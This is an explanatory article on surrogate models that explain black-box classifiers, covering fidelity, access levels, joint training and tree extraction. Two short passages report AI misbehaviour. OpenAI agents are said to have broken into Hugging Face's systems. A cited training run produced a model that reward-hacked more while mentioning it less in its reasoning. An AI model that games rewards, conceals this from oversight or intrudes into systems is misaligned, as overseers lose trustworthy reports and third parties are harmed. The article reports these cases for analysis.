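# Surrogate explainers: separate models that explain a black box without changing it

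## The original model and the second model that explains it

A surrogate explainer is a model trained to imitate or describe another model whose workings people cannot follow. The opaque model, called the original or the black box, still makes the decisions, and people read the explainer to learn how the black box reaches them. A "model" here is a program that has learned from past examples to turn an input into an output. For instance, a lender's model takes an applicant's income, age and payment record (its input features) and returns a probability of default or a yes or no. The idea of a surrogate explainer is nearly as old as explainable AI. TREPAN, a method for extracting a decision tree from a neural network, dates from the mid-1990s.

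Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated for anyone to follow and for proprietary models that outsiders may not inspect. Random forests are a common example of the first kind. A random forest combines the answers of, say, 100 decision trees. Anyone can read one tree, which is a chain of questions such as "is income below 30,000?", but nobody can follow a hundred at once. Neural networks are harder still, since they pass the input through many layers of arithmetic, and the individual numbers along the way need not mean anything to a person. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque because its vendor keeps the formula secret. The formula might be quite short, but outsiders can't check.

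The strongest language models are opaque because they are both secret and complex. Their owners run them on their own machines and let outsiders send in text and read the reply. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, but *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out that such networks are so complicated that information about their insides is hard to use. A surrogate avoids both problems because building one requires only the original model's inputs and outputs.

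### Fitting the second model

The basic procedure is short.

1. Collect a set of inputs, say 5,000 loan applications. They may or may not be the ones on which the lender trained the original.
2. Run each application through the original and record what comes out.
3. Choose a readable type of model, such as a small decision tree, a list of if-then rules or a weighted sum of a few features, and fit it to the recorded outputs.
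4. Compare the two models on applications left out of the fitting, then show people the readable one. The original goes on deciding.

A surrogate differs from an ordinary model at step 3. An ordinary loan model learns from pairs (X, y), where X is the applicant's data and y is whether the applicant repaid. A surrogate learns from pairs (X, f(X)), where f(X) is the original model's output, so its training data doesn't include the true outcomes (notation from *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021). If the original wrongly turns down every applicant under 25, a good surrogate does too, and a person reading it can spot the rule.

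Fitting a surrogate means balancing simplicity against fidelity to the original model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the task as choosing the surrogate g that minimises L(g, f) + λR(g). The term L measures how far g departs from the original f, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much fidelity the builder will give up for simplicity. The surrogate may become as unreadable as the original if λ is zero, while a very large λ shrinks it to a single question that is easy to read but mostly wrong about the original.

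A surrogate is an explainer that imitates the original model, but not all explainers do this. For example, a language model trained to describe in English what happens inside a loan-approval model doesn't make loan decisions itself. Engineers also use "surrogate" for a fast substitute for a slow simulation, such as a formula that replaces hours of computing airflow over a wing. They use these substitutes for speed and don't need to be able to read them, but a surrogate explainer is useless if no one can read it.

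A global surrogate is meant to hold for all inputs, while a local surrogate is meant to hold only for inputs close to one case. Local surrogates exist because a simple model can often approximate a complicated one in a small region but not across all inputs. Poyiadzi and colleagues show this with a neural network trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They picked one point, drew 2,000 others at random from a circle around it, fitted a straight-line classifier to the network's answers, and repeated this with smaller and smaller circles. As the circles shrank, agreement with the network rose and then levelled off, and the weight on one of the two features changed from positive to negative. A reader would therefore draw opposite conclusions about that feature from the widest surrogate and a narrower one. A local surrogate also has less coverage, which is the size of the region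 where it applies, so one that is perfect for an applicant and people very similar to her is of little use for anyone else.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the original. In its general form it is 1 minus the expected disagreement between the two over a stated set of inputs:

fidelity = 1 − E[ d( g(X), f(X) ) ]

Here X is an input drawn from the stated set, d measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E takes the average. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) defines fidelity only relative to a specified distribution of inputs, which need not be the one that supplied the fitting data. A surrogate can do well on one set and badly on another, which is one of several ways a fidelity score can mislead.

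The same form also applies beyond decisions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation of a neural network as a surrogate for answering a stated set of questions about the network, including what it would output if an internal value were different. The paper scores the explanation by its average error across those questions. Agreement between the two models' ordinary outputs is called prediction fidelity.

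Two choices of d cover most of the practice. For yes-or-no decisions, let d be 0 when the models give the same answer and 1 when they differ. Fidelity is then the agreement rate, the share of inputs on which they match. For numerical outputs such as probabilities, let d be the squared gap between the two outputs divided by the variance of the original's outputs. Fidelity is then R²:

R² = 1 − Σ( g(x) − f(x) )² / Σ( f(x) − f̄ )²

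where f̄ is the original's average output. R² is the share of the variation in the original's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no better than quoting the original's average every time, and a bad surrogate can go below 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² in this way for local surrogates. There is a near-relative to watch for: Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, use the squared correlation, r², which forgives differences of scale. A surrogate whose every output was exactly half the original's would get a perfect r² and a poor R².

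Two surrogates can have nearly the same R² but different agreement rates. Suppose the original model gives four applicants default probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their squared distances from the average, 0.5, add up to 0.20. A surrogate that returns 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 is off by 0.1 twice, so its squared errors add up to 0.02 and its R² is 0.90. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.5, this surrogate agrees with the original on all four decisions. A second surrogate matches the original exactly on three applicants but returns 0.55 instead of 0.4 for the other. Its R² is 0.89, but it agrees on only three of the four decisions.

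Accuracy measures how often a model is right about what really happens, which neither of these numbers does. Suppose we know the later history of ten loan applicants. The original model was right about eight of them, and the surrogate gives the same answer as the original for nine. There are only two possible answers, so one model is right about the remaining applicant and the other is wrong. The surrogate therefore gets seven applicants right if the original was right about that person, and nine if the original was wrong. Fidelity is 90% in both cases.

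The surrogate with nine correct predicts better than the one with seven, but it is no better as an explanation, since each disagrees with the original on one applicant in ten. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would get eight right and repeat both of the original's mistakes. A model that was right about all ten applicants would have a fidelity of only 80%. For two-way decisions, the surrogate's accuracy can differ from the original's by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree.

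Rudin argues that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is still wrong in a tenth of cases, and that someone who can't tell whether their case is one of them has no grounds for trusting the explanation or the original model. That seems right for a defendant or loan applicant contesting a single decision. The argument has less force for an analyst who wants to understand a lender's general policy and can accept some exceptions.

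Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) based a method, *Distill-and-Compare*, on the distinction between fidelity and accuracy. They trained two readable models of the same type on the same loans from Lending Club, an online lender. They fitted one, the surrogate, to the company's risk ratings and the other to whether the borrower defaulted. The surrogate's root-mean-square error was about 2.6 points on a rating scale from 2 to 36. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the other model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. So the ratings were fairly easy to imitate, although the defaults were hard to predict. Comparing the two models also showed that having a mortgage around the 2007–2008 housing crisis affected real default risk far more than it affected the company's rating. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated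 its model cautiously, with a lag.

### Four degrees of access

The kind of explainer someone can build depends on what information the original model's owner makes available. People usually sort this into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they use the labels inconsistently, so it is safer to go by the information itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify access to some of a network's internal numbers as grey-box. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes that "white-box" sometimes means only seeing a classifier's raw score.

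A surrogate can be built from as little as stored outputs, meaning a file of past inputs with the original model's answer beside each. Lending Club's published loans are such a file, and Tan and colleagues never queried the model behind them. Such a file can be enough. To test their method, they took a known formula for the risk that a person stopped by the New York police carries a weapon, which gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others, and used it to label 126,457 records with 40 features. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature zero. But stored outputs limit the builder to the cases that occurred and the features someone recorded. For COMPAS, a statistical test by Tan and colleagues suggested that the public data lacked something important that the score uses, and no surrogate they tried, readable or otherwise, imitated the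 score well.

Access was similarly limited in a recent investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

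Query access lets the builder send new inputs to the original model and see its outputs. The builder can generate a thousand near-copies of one applicant and fit a local surrogate to the outputs, or send extra queries where a global surrogate's predictions are still uncertain. Queries also allow ablation, which means removing part of an input to see what changes. The builder can delete a sentence from a text, but removing the payment record from a loan application means replacing it with something neutral, such as the average record. If the original model returns decisions without scores, an ablation reveals only whether the decision flipped.

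Output probabilities show how far the original model's output moved. They also help the surrogate fit better. As Burger notes, default probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "refuse" when the original reports only its decision, so the surrogate cannot learn the difference. Many methods convert the probabilities into log-odds, which are the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.8 gives ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4. The conversion helps because many models add up evidence on the log-odds scale. It also separates cases that are close together near certainty, since 0.99 and 0.999 differ by 0.009 as probabilities but by 2.3 in log-odds.

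Once a scale is chosen, an ablation yields an attribution, a score for how much one part of the input changed the output. If an applicant's default probability is 0.8 with her missed payments on file and 0.5 without them, the missed payments have an attribution of about 1.4 in log-odds. Removing one item at a time is the simplest method. Vidal and Ferry describe Shapley values, which require more computation because they average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. Two models with matching outputs can have different attributions, so a separate measure, attribution fidelity, captures how well the surrogate and the original agree on which parts of the input matter.

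For a language model answering yes or no, the log-odds are the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". According to Chlenski and colleagues, commercial interfaces provide log-probabilities for at most a handful of likely words, and those for the Claude and GPT-5 families provided none.

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally between input and output, and access to them is the deepest of the four degrees. Their link to the log-odds is simple in a language model. The final layer holds a list of activations, z. Each possible next word has a fixed list of its own, u, of the same length, and the word's score is the dot product z·u: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. To turn a score into a log-probability, the network subtracts a constant that is the same for every word. In the difference between "yes" and "no" that constant cancels, which leaves

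log-odds = z · (u_yes − u_no)

An outsider who cannot see the activations can sometimes still compute the log-odds, which depend on the activations only along the yes–no direction. Deleting a sentence from the prompt shifts the activation vector z, and the sentence's attribution is the part of that shift along this direction. A large shift at right angles to it leaves the log-odds unchanged, so someone with only the probabilities would conclude that the sentence did nothing, even though its effect is visible in the activations. With access to the activations, a builder can fit a transparent network to the original's internal activity or train a language model to describe that activity in words.

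How much deeper access helps depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to audit other models and varied what the auditing networks received. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access when estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups. Access to the internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the answer to one input as the answer to another. In detecting lies by language models, the first level of access to the activations brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies absent from the training data.

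## What is gained and lost by keeping the two models separate

Outsiders who want to understand a black box have to fit a surrogate to whatever its owner lets them see. The owner can also replace the black box with a readable model, or train the black box and its surrogate together so that they behave more alike. Both of these options can change the decisions people receive, while fitting a surrogate to a finished black box does not.

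### A readable model in place of the black box

If a single readable model both makes the predictions and explains them, fidelity is perfect because the explanation is the model itself. The usual worry is that such a model will be less accurate than a black box. Rudin argues that this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth for structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something recognisable, such as age or number of missed payments. Her example of the myth is a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models get easier to explain but has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

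Part of Rudin's evidence concerns COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, produced a three-rule alternative. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The two models had similar rates of false positives and false negatives on records from Broward County, Florida. This comparison alone is weak evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be a strong competitor. But Rudin also cites studies in which readable and opaque machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well across many types of crime.

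A short list is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin's other main case is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The project used messy data from free-text trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Larger gains came from examining the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and then building better features. The most accurate of the resulting models used only a few features.

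Rudin's claim is about what a team can achieve by working on a problem, so a single run on a standard dataset doesn't test it. Such runs often show a gap between readable models and black boxes. *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.72 for a linear model and 0.78 for a neural network on Adult, a standard set of census records. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Nobody reworked the features, and a linear model is about the simplest kind of readable model, so this result hardly refutes Rudin, but it does suggest that equal accuracy takes effort.

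Some of that effort is computation. CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. Trying every possible list of rules could take a laptop until the end of the universe, even on a fairly small dataset, but CORELS uses theorems to discard most lists without testing them and solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. The rest of the effort comes from people who know the field well enough to choose the features, and Rudin concedes that many organisations employ nobody who can do this. She thinks that analysts' time still costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high.

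Frontier language models have no comparable readable alternative. Three rules can match COMPAS because a few columns of data contain most of the information, but a language model takes in text of any length and writes text back. Nobody knows how to write working software or answer open-ended medical questions with a rule list or a scorecard. The nearest readable models are small networks with most of their weights set to zero. For such tasks, the choice is between an imperfect explanation and none. Rudin's policy proposal allows for this, since it would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well. This argument applies only to tasks that need a language model. A lender that pastes incomes and payment records into a chatbot and asks for a yes or no still has a structured problem, and should find out whether a scorecard would do as well.

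### Training the two models together

Joint training keeps the black box but changes what it learns. In its simplest form, training minimises

error(f, y) + λ · distance(f, g)

where f is the black box, y the true outcome and g the surrogate. The first term is ordinary prediction error, and the second is a penalty for differing from the surrogate. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for fidelity. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

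Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, try two ways of training a black box to agree more closely with a readable model. In pre-hoc training, they train the readable model first, freeze it, and then train the black box to bring its predictions closer to the readable model's. In co-hoc training, they train both models at once, and the objective also includes the readable model's own prediction error. They measure the distance between the models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two models' predicted probabilities and measures how far each model is from that average. It is zero when the predictions are identical.

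The readable model was a logistic regression with few features, and the black box was a factorization machine, which adds the effects of pairs of features to a weighted sum. Accuracy and fidelity are both AUC scores, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The positive cases are set by the true outcomes for accuracy and by the other model's predictions for fidelity. On 10,459 applications for home-equity credit, co-hoc training raised fidelity from 0.773 to 0.857, while accuracy rose slightly from 0.770 to 0.774.

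The trade-off is clearer in a dataset of a million film ratings. With λ at 0.5, fidelity rose from 0.888 to 0.948 and accuracy fell from 0.808 to 0.804. With λ at 1, fidelity reached 0.987 but accuracy fell to 0.792. The readable model alone had an accuracy of 0.788, so at λ = 1 the black box had lost about four-fifths of its lead.

These fidelity gains probably overstate the benefit of joint training. The starting figures compare the black box with a readable model that had not been fitted to the black box's outputs, and an ordinary surrogate might have achieved part of the gain without joint training.

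Charalampakos and colleagues used a fairer baseline, a linear surrogate fitted to the finished network. They also avoided choosing λ by hand. At each training step, their algorithm computes which small change to the network would reduce prediction error and which would bring it closer to the surrogate, then mixes the two so that both errors fall. Training stops when no mix improves both. In the table of their results, the "gap" is the average squared difference between network and surrogate, so lower is better.

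| Dataset | Accuracy measure | Linear model alone | Network trained alone | Network trained jointly | Gap, surrogate fitted afterwards | Gap, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | F1, higher is better | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.000012 |
| Magic | F1, higher is better | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |
| Housing | squared error, lower is better | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
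| Power | squared error, lower is better | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |

The gap shrank by at least 95% on every dataset. According to the paper's summary, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but on Magic the network lost four, half its lead over the linear model. The smallest gaps are also somewhat suspect. For Adult, the paper reports a spread of ±0.004 around 0.000012, and a quantity that can't go below zero should not vary that much. But even a gap of 0.004 would be a twentieth of the baseline.

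Charalampakos and colleagues also trained the network and surrogate side by side, but optimized the network only for accuracy and the surrogate only for fidelity. The gaps on Adult and Housing were then 0.09 and 0.31, no better than fitting the surrogate afterwards. The improvement from joint training therefore came from changing the network, which made it behave almost like a linear model. When the match is that close, one may wonder why the owner doesn't simply use the surrogate instead of the network.

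They also tested a compromise, which they rate as inferior. They trained a copy of a finished network, with one penalty for departing from the original's outputs and another for departing from the surrogate's. Accuracy held at 0.78 on Adult and 0.86 on Magic, and the gaps fell to 0.01 and 0.04. An owner who needs to preserve accuracy might well prefer this version.

Training the two models jointly takes more computation up front, because every step updates both. Once training ends, the explanation is ready and takes almost no further computation to read. The method requires control over the original model's training, and both models must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in their internal weights changes their outputs smoothly. Ordinary decision trees and rule lists aren't differentiable, so they can't serve as the surrogate.

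### Fitting a surrogate to a frozen original

Freezing the original model before fitting the surrogate leaves the original's accuracy unchanged. But the surrogate's fidelity depends on how closely a simple model can match a complicated one, and sometimes the match is poor. In the Housing experiment, the linear surrogate fitted afterwards was further from the network (0.31) than the network was from the true house prices (0.23).

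The car insurance article in the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* reports a more successful surrogate, whose prediction errors on French motor policies were nearly identical to those of the black box. The black box was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The surrogate was a generalised linear model, a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, which insurers already use for pricing. The result supports using the surrogate to set prices, but it is weaker evidence that the surrogate matches XGBoost, since equally accurate models can produce different prices for the same driver.

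Leaving the original model unchanged has practical advantages. A bank that has spent months testing its loan model doesn't have to repeat the tests when it adds a surrogate, and it can add one to a model that has been running for years. It can replace a poor surrogate without touching the loan model. It can also keep more than one, such as a decision tree for its loan officers and a weighted sum for its regulator. Outsiders can fit a surrogate without the lender's help, as Tan and colleagues did with Lending Club's published ratings.

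A global surrogate needs one batch of queries to the original, perhaps a few thousand, while a local surrogate needs a new batch for every case. At 1,000 queries per case, explaining 10,000 decisions takes ten million runs of the original. Acun and Nasraoui give this computing burden as one of their reasons for training the two models together. Whenever the owner updates the original, the old surrogate describes a model that no longer makes the decisions, and an outsider may not learn of the update.

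Rudin adds that people now have two models to debug. Suppose a surrogate for a loan model puts weight on the applicant's postcode. An analyst then has to find out whether the original model uses postcodes or the surrogate is using them as a proxy for something it fits badly. Still, a second model can expose faults in the first. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the image, which reflected the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She accepts that even a separate explainer would have revealed this.

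For the people affected, the most important loss is that the explanation doesn't bind the decision-maker. Say a surrogate indicates that a bank refused an applicant because her income was below 30,000. She gets a raise, applies again and is refused again. If the income rule were the bank's actual model, she could point to it and demand the loan. Because the rule came from a surrogate, the second refusal shows only that the surrogate was wrong, and the bank has broken no rule of its own. The law may not help her either. Rudin notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an explanation but not a readable model, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be faithful to the model behind the decision.

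### Keeping the explainer out of training

Separation also prevents a distortion that can arise when explanations feed back into training. If a developer penalises a loan model whenever its linear surrogate puts weight on postcodes, training can reduce the penalty by making the model ignore postcodes, or by making it use them only in combination with other features, in a pattern that a linear surrogate can't represent. In the second case, the surrogate gives postcodes a weight of zero even though they still affect the model's decisions. If the original model is frozen, fitting the surrogate changes only the surrogate, so the original can't adapt to it.

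The joint training described above carries less of this risk because it penalizes the difference in outputs, and the networks' outputs did change. The risk is greater when the penalty depends on the explanation's content.

Google's experience with a language model offers an analogy, though no surrogate was involved. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google checked the run for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Over the run, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

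In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the drop. This was one small run, not part of any production model. The analogy is also loose because the model wrote the reasoning itself, so the same training could change both its behaviour and its account of that behaviour. A surrogate has its own weights, so training could conceal the original's behaviour from it only indirectly, as in the postcode example. But in both cases, training that puts pressure on the description can change it without changing the behaviour it describes.

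Freezing the original model doesn't remove the pressure toward clean explanations if the developer keeps training new models. A lender might train twenty loan models, fit a surrogate to each and deploy the one whose surrogate shows no weight on postcodes. Even if training included no penalty based on the explanations, the lender has still selected for a clean one. The chosen model may ignore postcodes, or it may use them in a way the surrogate missed.

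## Fitting a readable model to the whole of the original

In the early 1990s, researchers who wanted to interpret a neural network usually tried to translate its weights into rules. Many of their methods needed a special architecture or training procedure, and the rule sets tended to grow with the network. TREPAN instead fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, without using its weights. It therefore works on any classifier that can label new inputs, and later global surrogates take much the same approach.

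### How TREPAN grows a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik start with a trained network and its training examples. They replace each example's true outcome with the network's prediction and grow a decision tree from the top down. At each node, the algorithm chooses the test that best separates the examples by the class the network predicted.

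Ordinary tree learners run short of data as the tree gets deeper. If each question halves a set of 300 patients, only about 19 are left after four questions, too few to choose a fifth reliably. TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an oracle, which labels any input the algorithm generates. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs at a node before choosing its question. If 19 real patients reach the node, TREPAN generates 981 artificial ones and uses the network to label them.

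The artificial inputs must satisfy the constraints on their branch. If only loan applicants with an income below 30,000 and at least two missed payments reach a node, every applicant generated for that node must have both. TREPAN draws the other features at random, according to how often each value occurs in the training data.

Some constraints can be met in more than one way. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a branch that requires x₁ to be above 0.4 and either x₁ to be below 0.6 or x₂ to be true. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₂ is true half the time. Given that x₁ is above 0.4, the chance that it is below 0.6 is 1/3, and the chance that x₂ is true is 1/2. TREPAN picks one of these two conditions to enforce in proportion to those chances, so it picks the condition on x₁ with probability 2/5 and the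 condition on x₂ with probability 3/5. If it picks the condition on x₂, it sets x₂ to true and draws x₁ from anywhere between 0.4 and 1.

TREPAN's splits can combine several conditions. An m-of-n split lists n conditions and sends an input down the "yes" branch if at least m of them hold. For example, a lender's tree might test whether at least two of these hold: income below 30,000, two or more missed payments, and less than a year in the job. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five tests to express this rule. To build an m-of-n split, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m fixed or raising it by one. It doesn't use the same feature in two m-of-n splits on one path, because generating inputs that satisfy both could require solving a hard logic problem.

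Most tree learners finish one branch before moving to the next. That order makes little difference if the tree will be completed anyway, but TREPAN works to a size limit, so it first expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

TREPAN scores each node by reach × (1 − fidelity) and expands the highest-scoring node first. Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree currently agrees with the network. The score is therefore the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the tree and the network disagree. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network. A node with reach 0.30 and fidelity 0.90 scores 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03. One with reach 0.10 and fidelity 0.60 scores 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so TREPAN expands it first, even though three times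 as many inputs reach the other node.

Craven and Shavlik made a node a permanent leaf once they were 95% confident that the network gives the same answer to at least 95% of the inputs reaching it. Craven's thesis gives the number of inputs needed as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z comes from the normal distribution. With ε = 0.05 and z = 1.645, that is 52 inputs, and if the network's answer to even one of them differs, the node stays open. The tree also stops growing when it has 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a question), as many as in a full tree four questions deep.

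### How well the trees matched the networks

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-way classification problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for proteins, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they learned trees directly from the data with the standard algorithm C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, which, like TREPAN, uses m-of-n splits. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

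| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Extracted tree fidelity | Network's mistakes repeated by extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

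The extracted trees were more accurate than the directly learned ones on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Although the extracted trees never see the true outcomes, they were learned from networks that had generalised better than the directly learned trees, and TREPAN could use those networks to label any number of inputs. The choice of problems also favoured the extracted trees. Craven deliberately picked ones on which networks beat trees, since there would otherwise be little reason to extract a tree. The extracted trees were also compact. For protein coding, they had 10 internal nodes on average, compared with 155 for the C4.5 trees.

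The promoter tree agreed with the true answers more often than with the network. The network was wrong on 9.4% of test cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and they disagreed on 14.3%. Exactly one of them is wrong in each disagreement, so these figures imply that the tree alone was wrong on about 8.65% of cases and the network alone on about 5.65%. Both were wrong on only about 3.75%, so someone reading the tree to find the network's mistakes would miss more than half of them.

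Craven later removed TREPAN's components one at a time to see which mattered, using six problems that included these four. The m-of-n splits raised fidelity for a given number of nodes on most problems. For promoters, one m-of-n question matched the network better than much larger trees of single-feature questions. Trees grown a whole level at a time had about the same fidelity as trees grown with the priority rule, so the rule's main benefit was that users could stop at any size.

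Generated inputs clearly helped on three of the six problems and made little difference on two. On the sixth, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN did considerably better without them. Many features of a telephone line depend on one another, but TREPAN draws them separately, so it produced misleading combinations. On a loan dataset, the same method could easily generate a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and part of the tree would then describe how the network treats impossible applicants.

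The thesis also shows where the disagreements occur. In one experiment, the original was a network that controlled simulated elevators by deciding whether a car should stop or continue. A tree with only four questions, which together listed 14 conditions, agreed with the network in about 90% of situations. Most of the disagreements came when the network rated the two actions almost equally. These matter little for understanding how the controller generally behaves, but similar ones would matter more in lending, where applicants close to the cut-off have the most reason to contest a refusal.

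### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Craven's later version of TREPAN allowed up to 31 internal nodes, used at least 10,000 inputs at each one and searched more widely for m-of-n splits. Fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7% to 89.1%. The average tree grew only from 9.2 to 11.7 internal nodes, but the number of conditions listed in those nodes rose from about 24 to 106, giving a reader more than four times as much to take in.

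A surrogate usually has to be more complex to achieve higher fidelity, but covering a smaller region of the data eases this trade-off. In a toy example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, a tree with seven leaves matches a black box on 92% of a grid of points covering all the data. A tree of the same size fitted to a smaller region could do at least as well, or a simpler tree could reach the same 92%. They saw the same pattern with weighted sums fitted to a classifier of diabetes data. As the region shrank, fidelity tended to rise, and the surrogates needed fewer features.

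A builder can fix any two of complexity, fidelity and coverage, then optimise the third. A regulator might insist on full coverage and at least 95% fidelity, then ask for the smallest tree that achieves both. A loan officer who can only use a one-page scorecard might fix its length and coverage and accept whatever fidelity those limits allow. If two surrogates are equally simple and faithful, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with wider coverage because its explanations generalise further.

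A surrogate can also cover all inputs by dividing them into regions and using a separate simple model in each. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) compares four algorithms that build trees with a small additive model at each leaf instead of a fixed answer. An additive model adds up a separate effect for each feature, so it can't represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. The tree has to capture interactions through the way it divides the inputs.

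Suppose missed payments count heavily against self-employed applicants but hardly against others. A tree can capture this completely with one question about employment and two weighted sums. If missed payments instead count a little more with every extra thousand of debt, the tree has to approximate a gradual change in steps. Loibl found that all four algorithms needed many regions to match smooth interactions of this kind closely, which made the trees hard to interpret.

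A surrogate can also imitate the black box on only some inputs. Vidal and Ferry describe "interpretable companions", rule lists that leave any input their rules don't cover to the black box. A lender could use one to explain its straightforward decisions, but applicants with unusual circumstances would get no explanation from it.

### Surrogates that equal the original on every input

A stricter standard requires g(x) = f(x) for every possible x, where g is the surrogate and f is the original. Testing can't establish this for an unknown black box, because a surrogate that matches it on 5,000 applicants could still differ on the next. But exact equality is possible if the builder can see the original's internal structure and that structure is simple enough.

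Tree ensembles such as random forests meet this condition. Suppose a forest's trees compare income only with 20,000, 30,000 and 50,000, and missed payments only with one and three. These thresholds divide income into four ranges and missed payments into three, which makes 12 boxes. Every tree gives the same answer throughout a box, so the forest does too. A single tree that sorts applicants into these boxes can therefore reproduce the forest exactly. It can also merge neighbouring boxes that have the same answer.

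Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, give an algorithm for finding the smallest such tree. For a rectangular region of boxes, the minimum depth is

- 0, if every box in the region has the same answer
- otherwise, 1 + the smallest value, over all possible cuts, of max(depth of one side, depth of the other side)

The algorithm solves small regions, stores the results and uses them to solve larger ones. The lending example has only 60 regions, but ten features with nine thresholds each produce 10 billion boxes and about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ regions. Vidal and colleagues derive bounds that let the algorithm skip many regions, and they find provably smallest trees for many datasets of practical interest. The problem is still NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Even checking whether a given tree always makes the same predictions as a given ensemble is NP-hard.

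The equivalent tree may be much larger than any tree in the ensemble. One way to build it is to attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Ten trees of depth 3, with eight leaves each, produce a tree up to 30 questions deep with up to 8¹⁰ leaves, or just over a billion. Even the smallest equivalent tree may be too large to read, though Vidal and colleagues prove that it is never deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths. They report that it usually reaches this limit only in cases constructed for the purpose.

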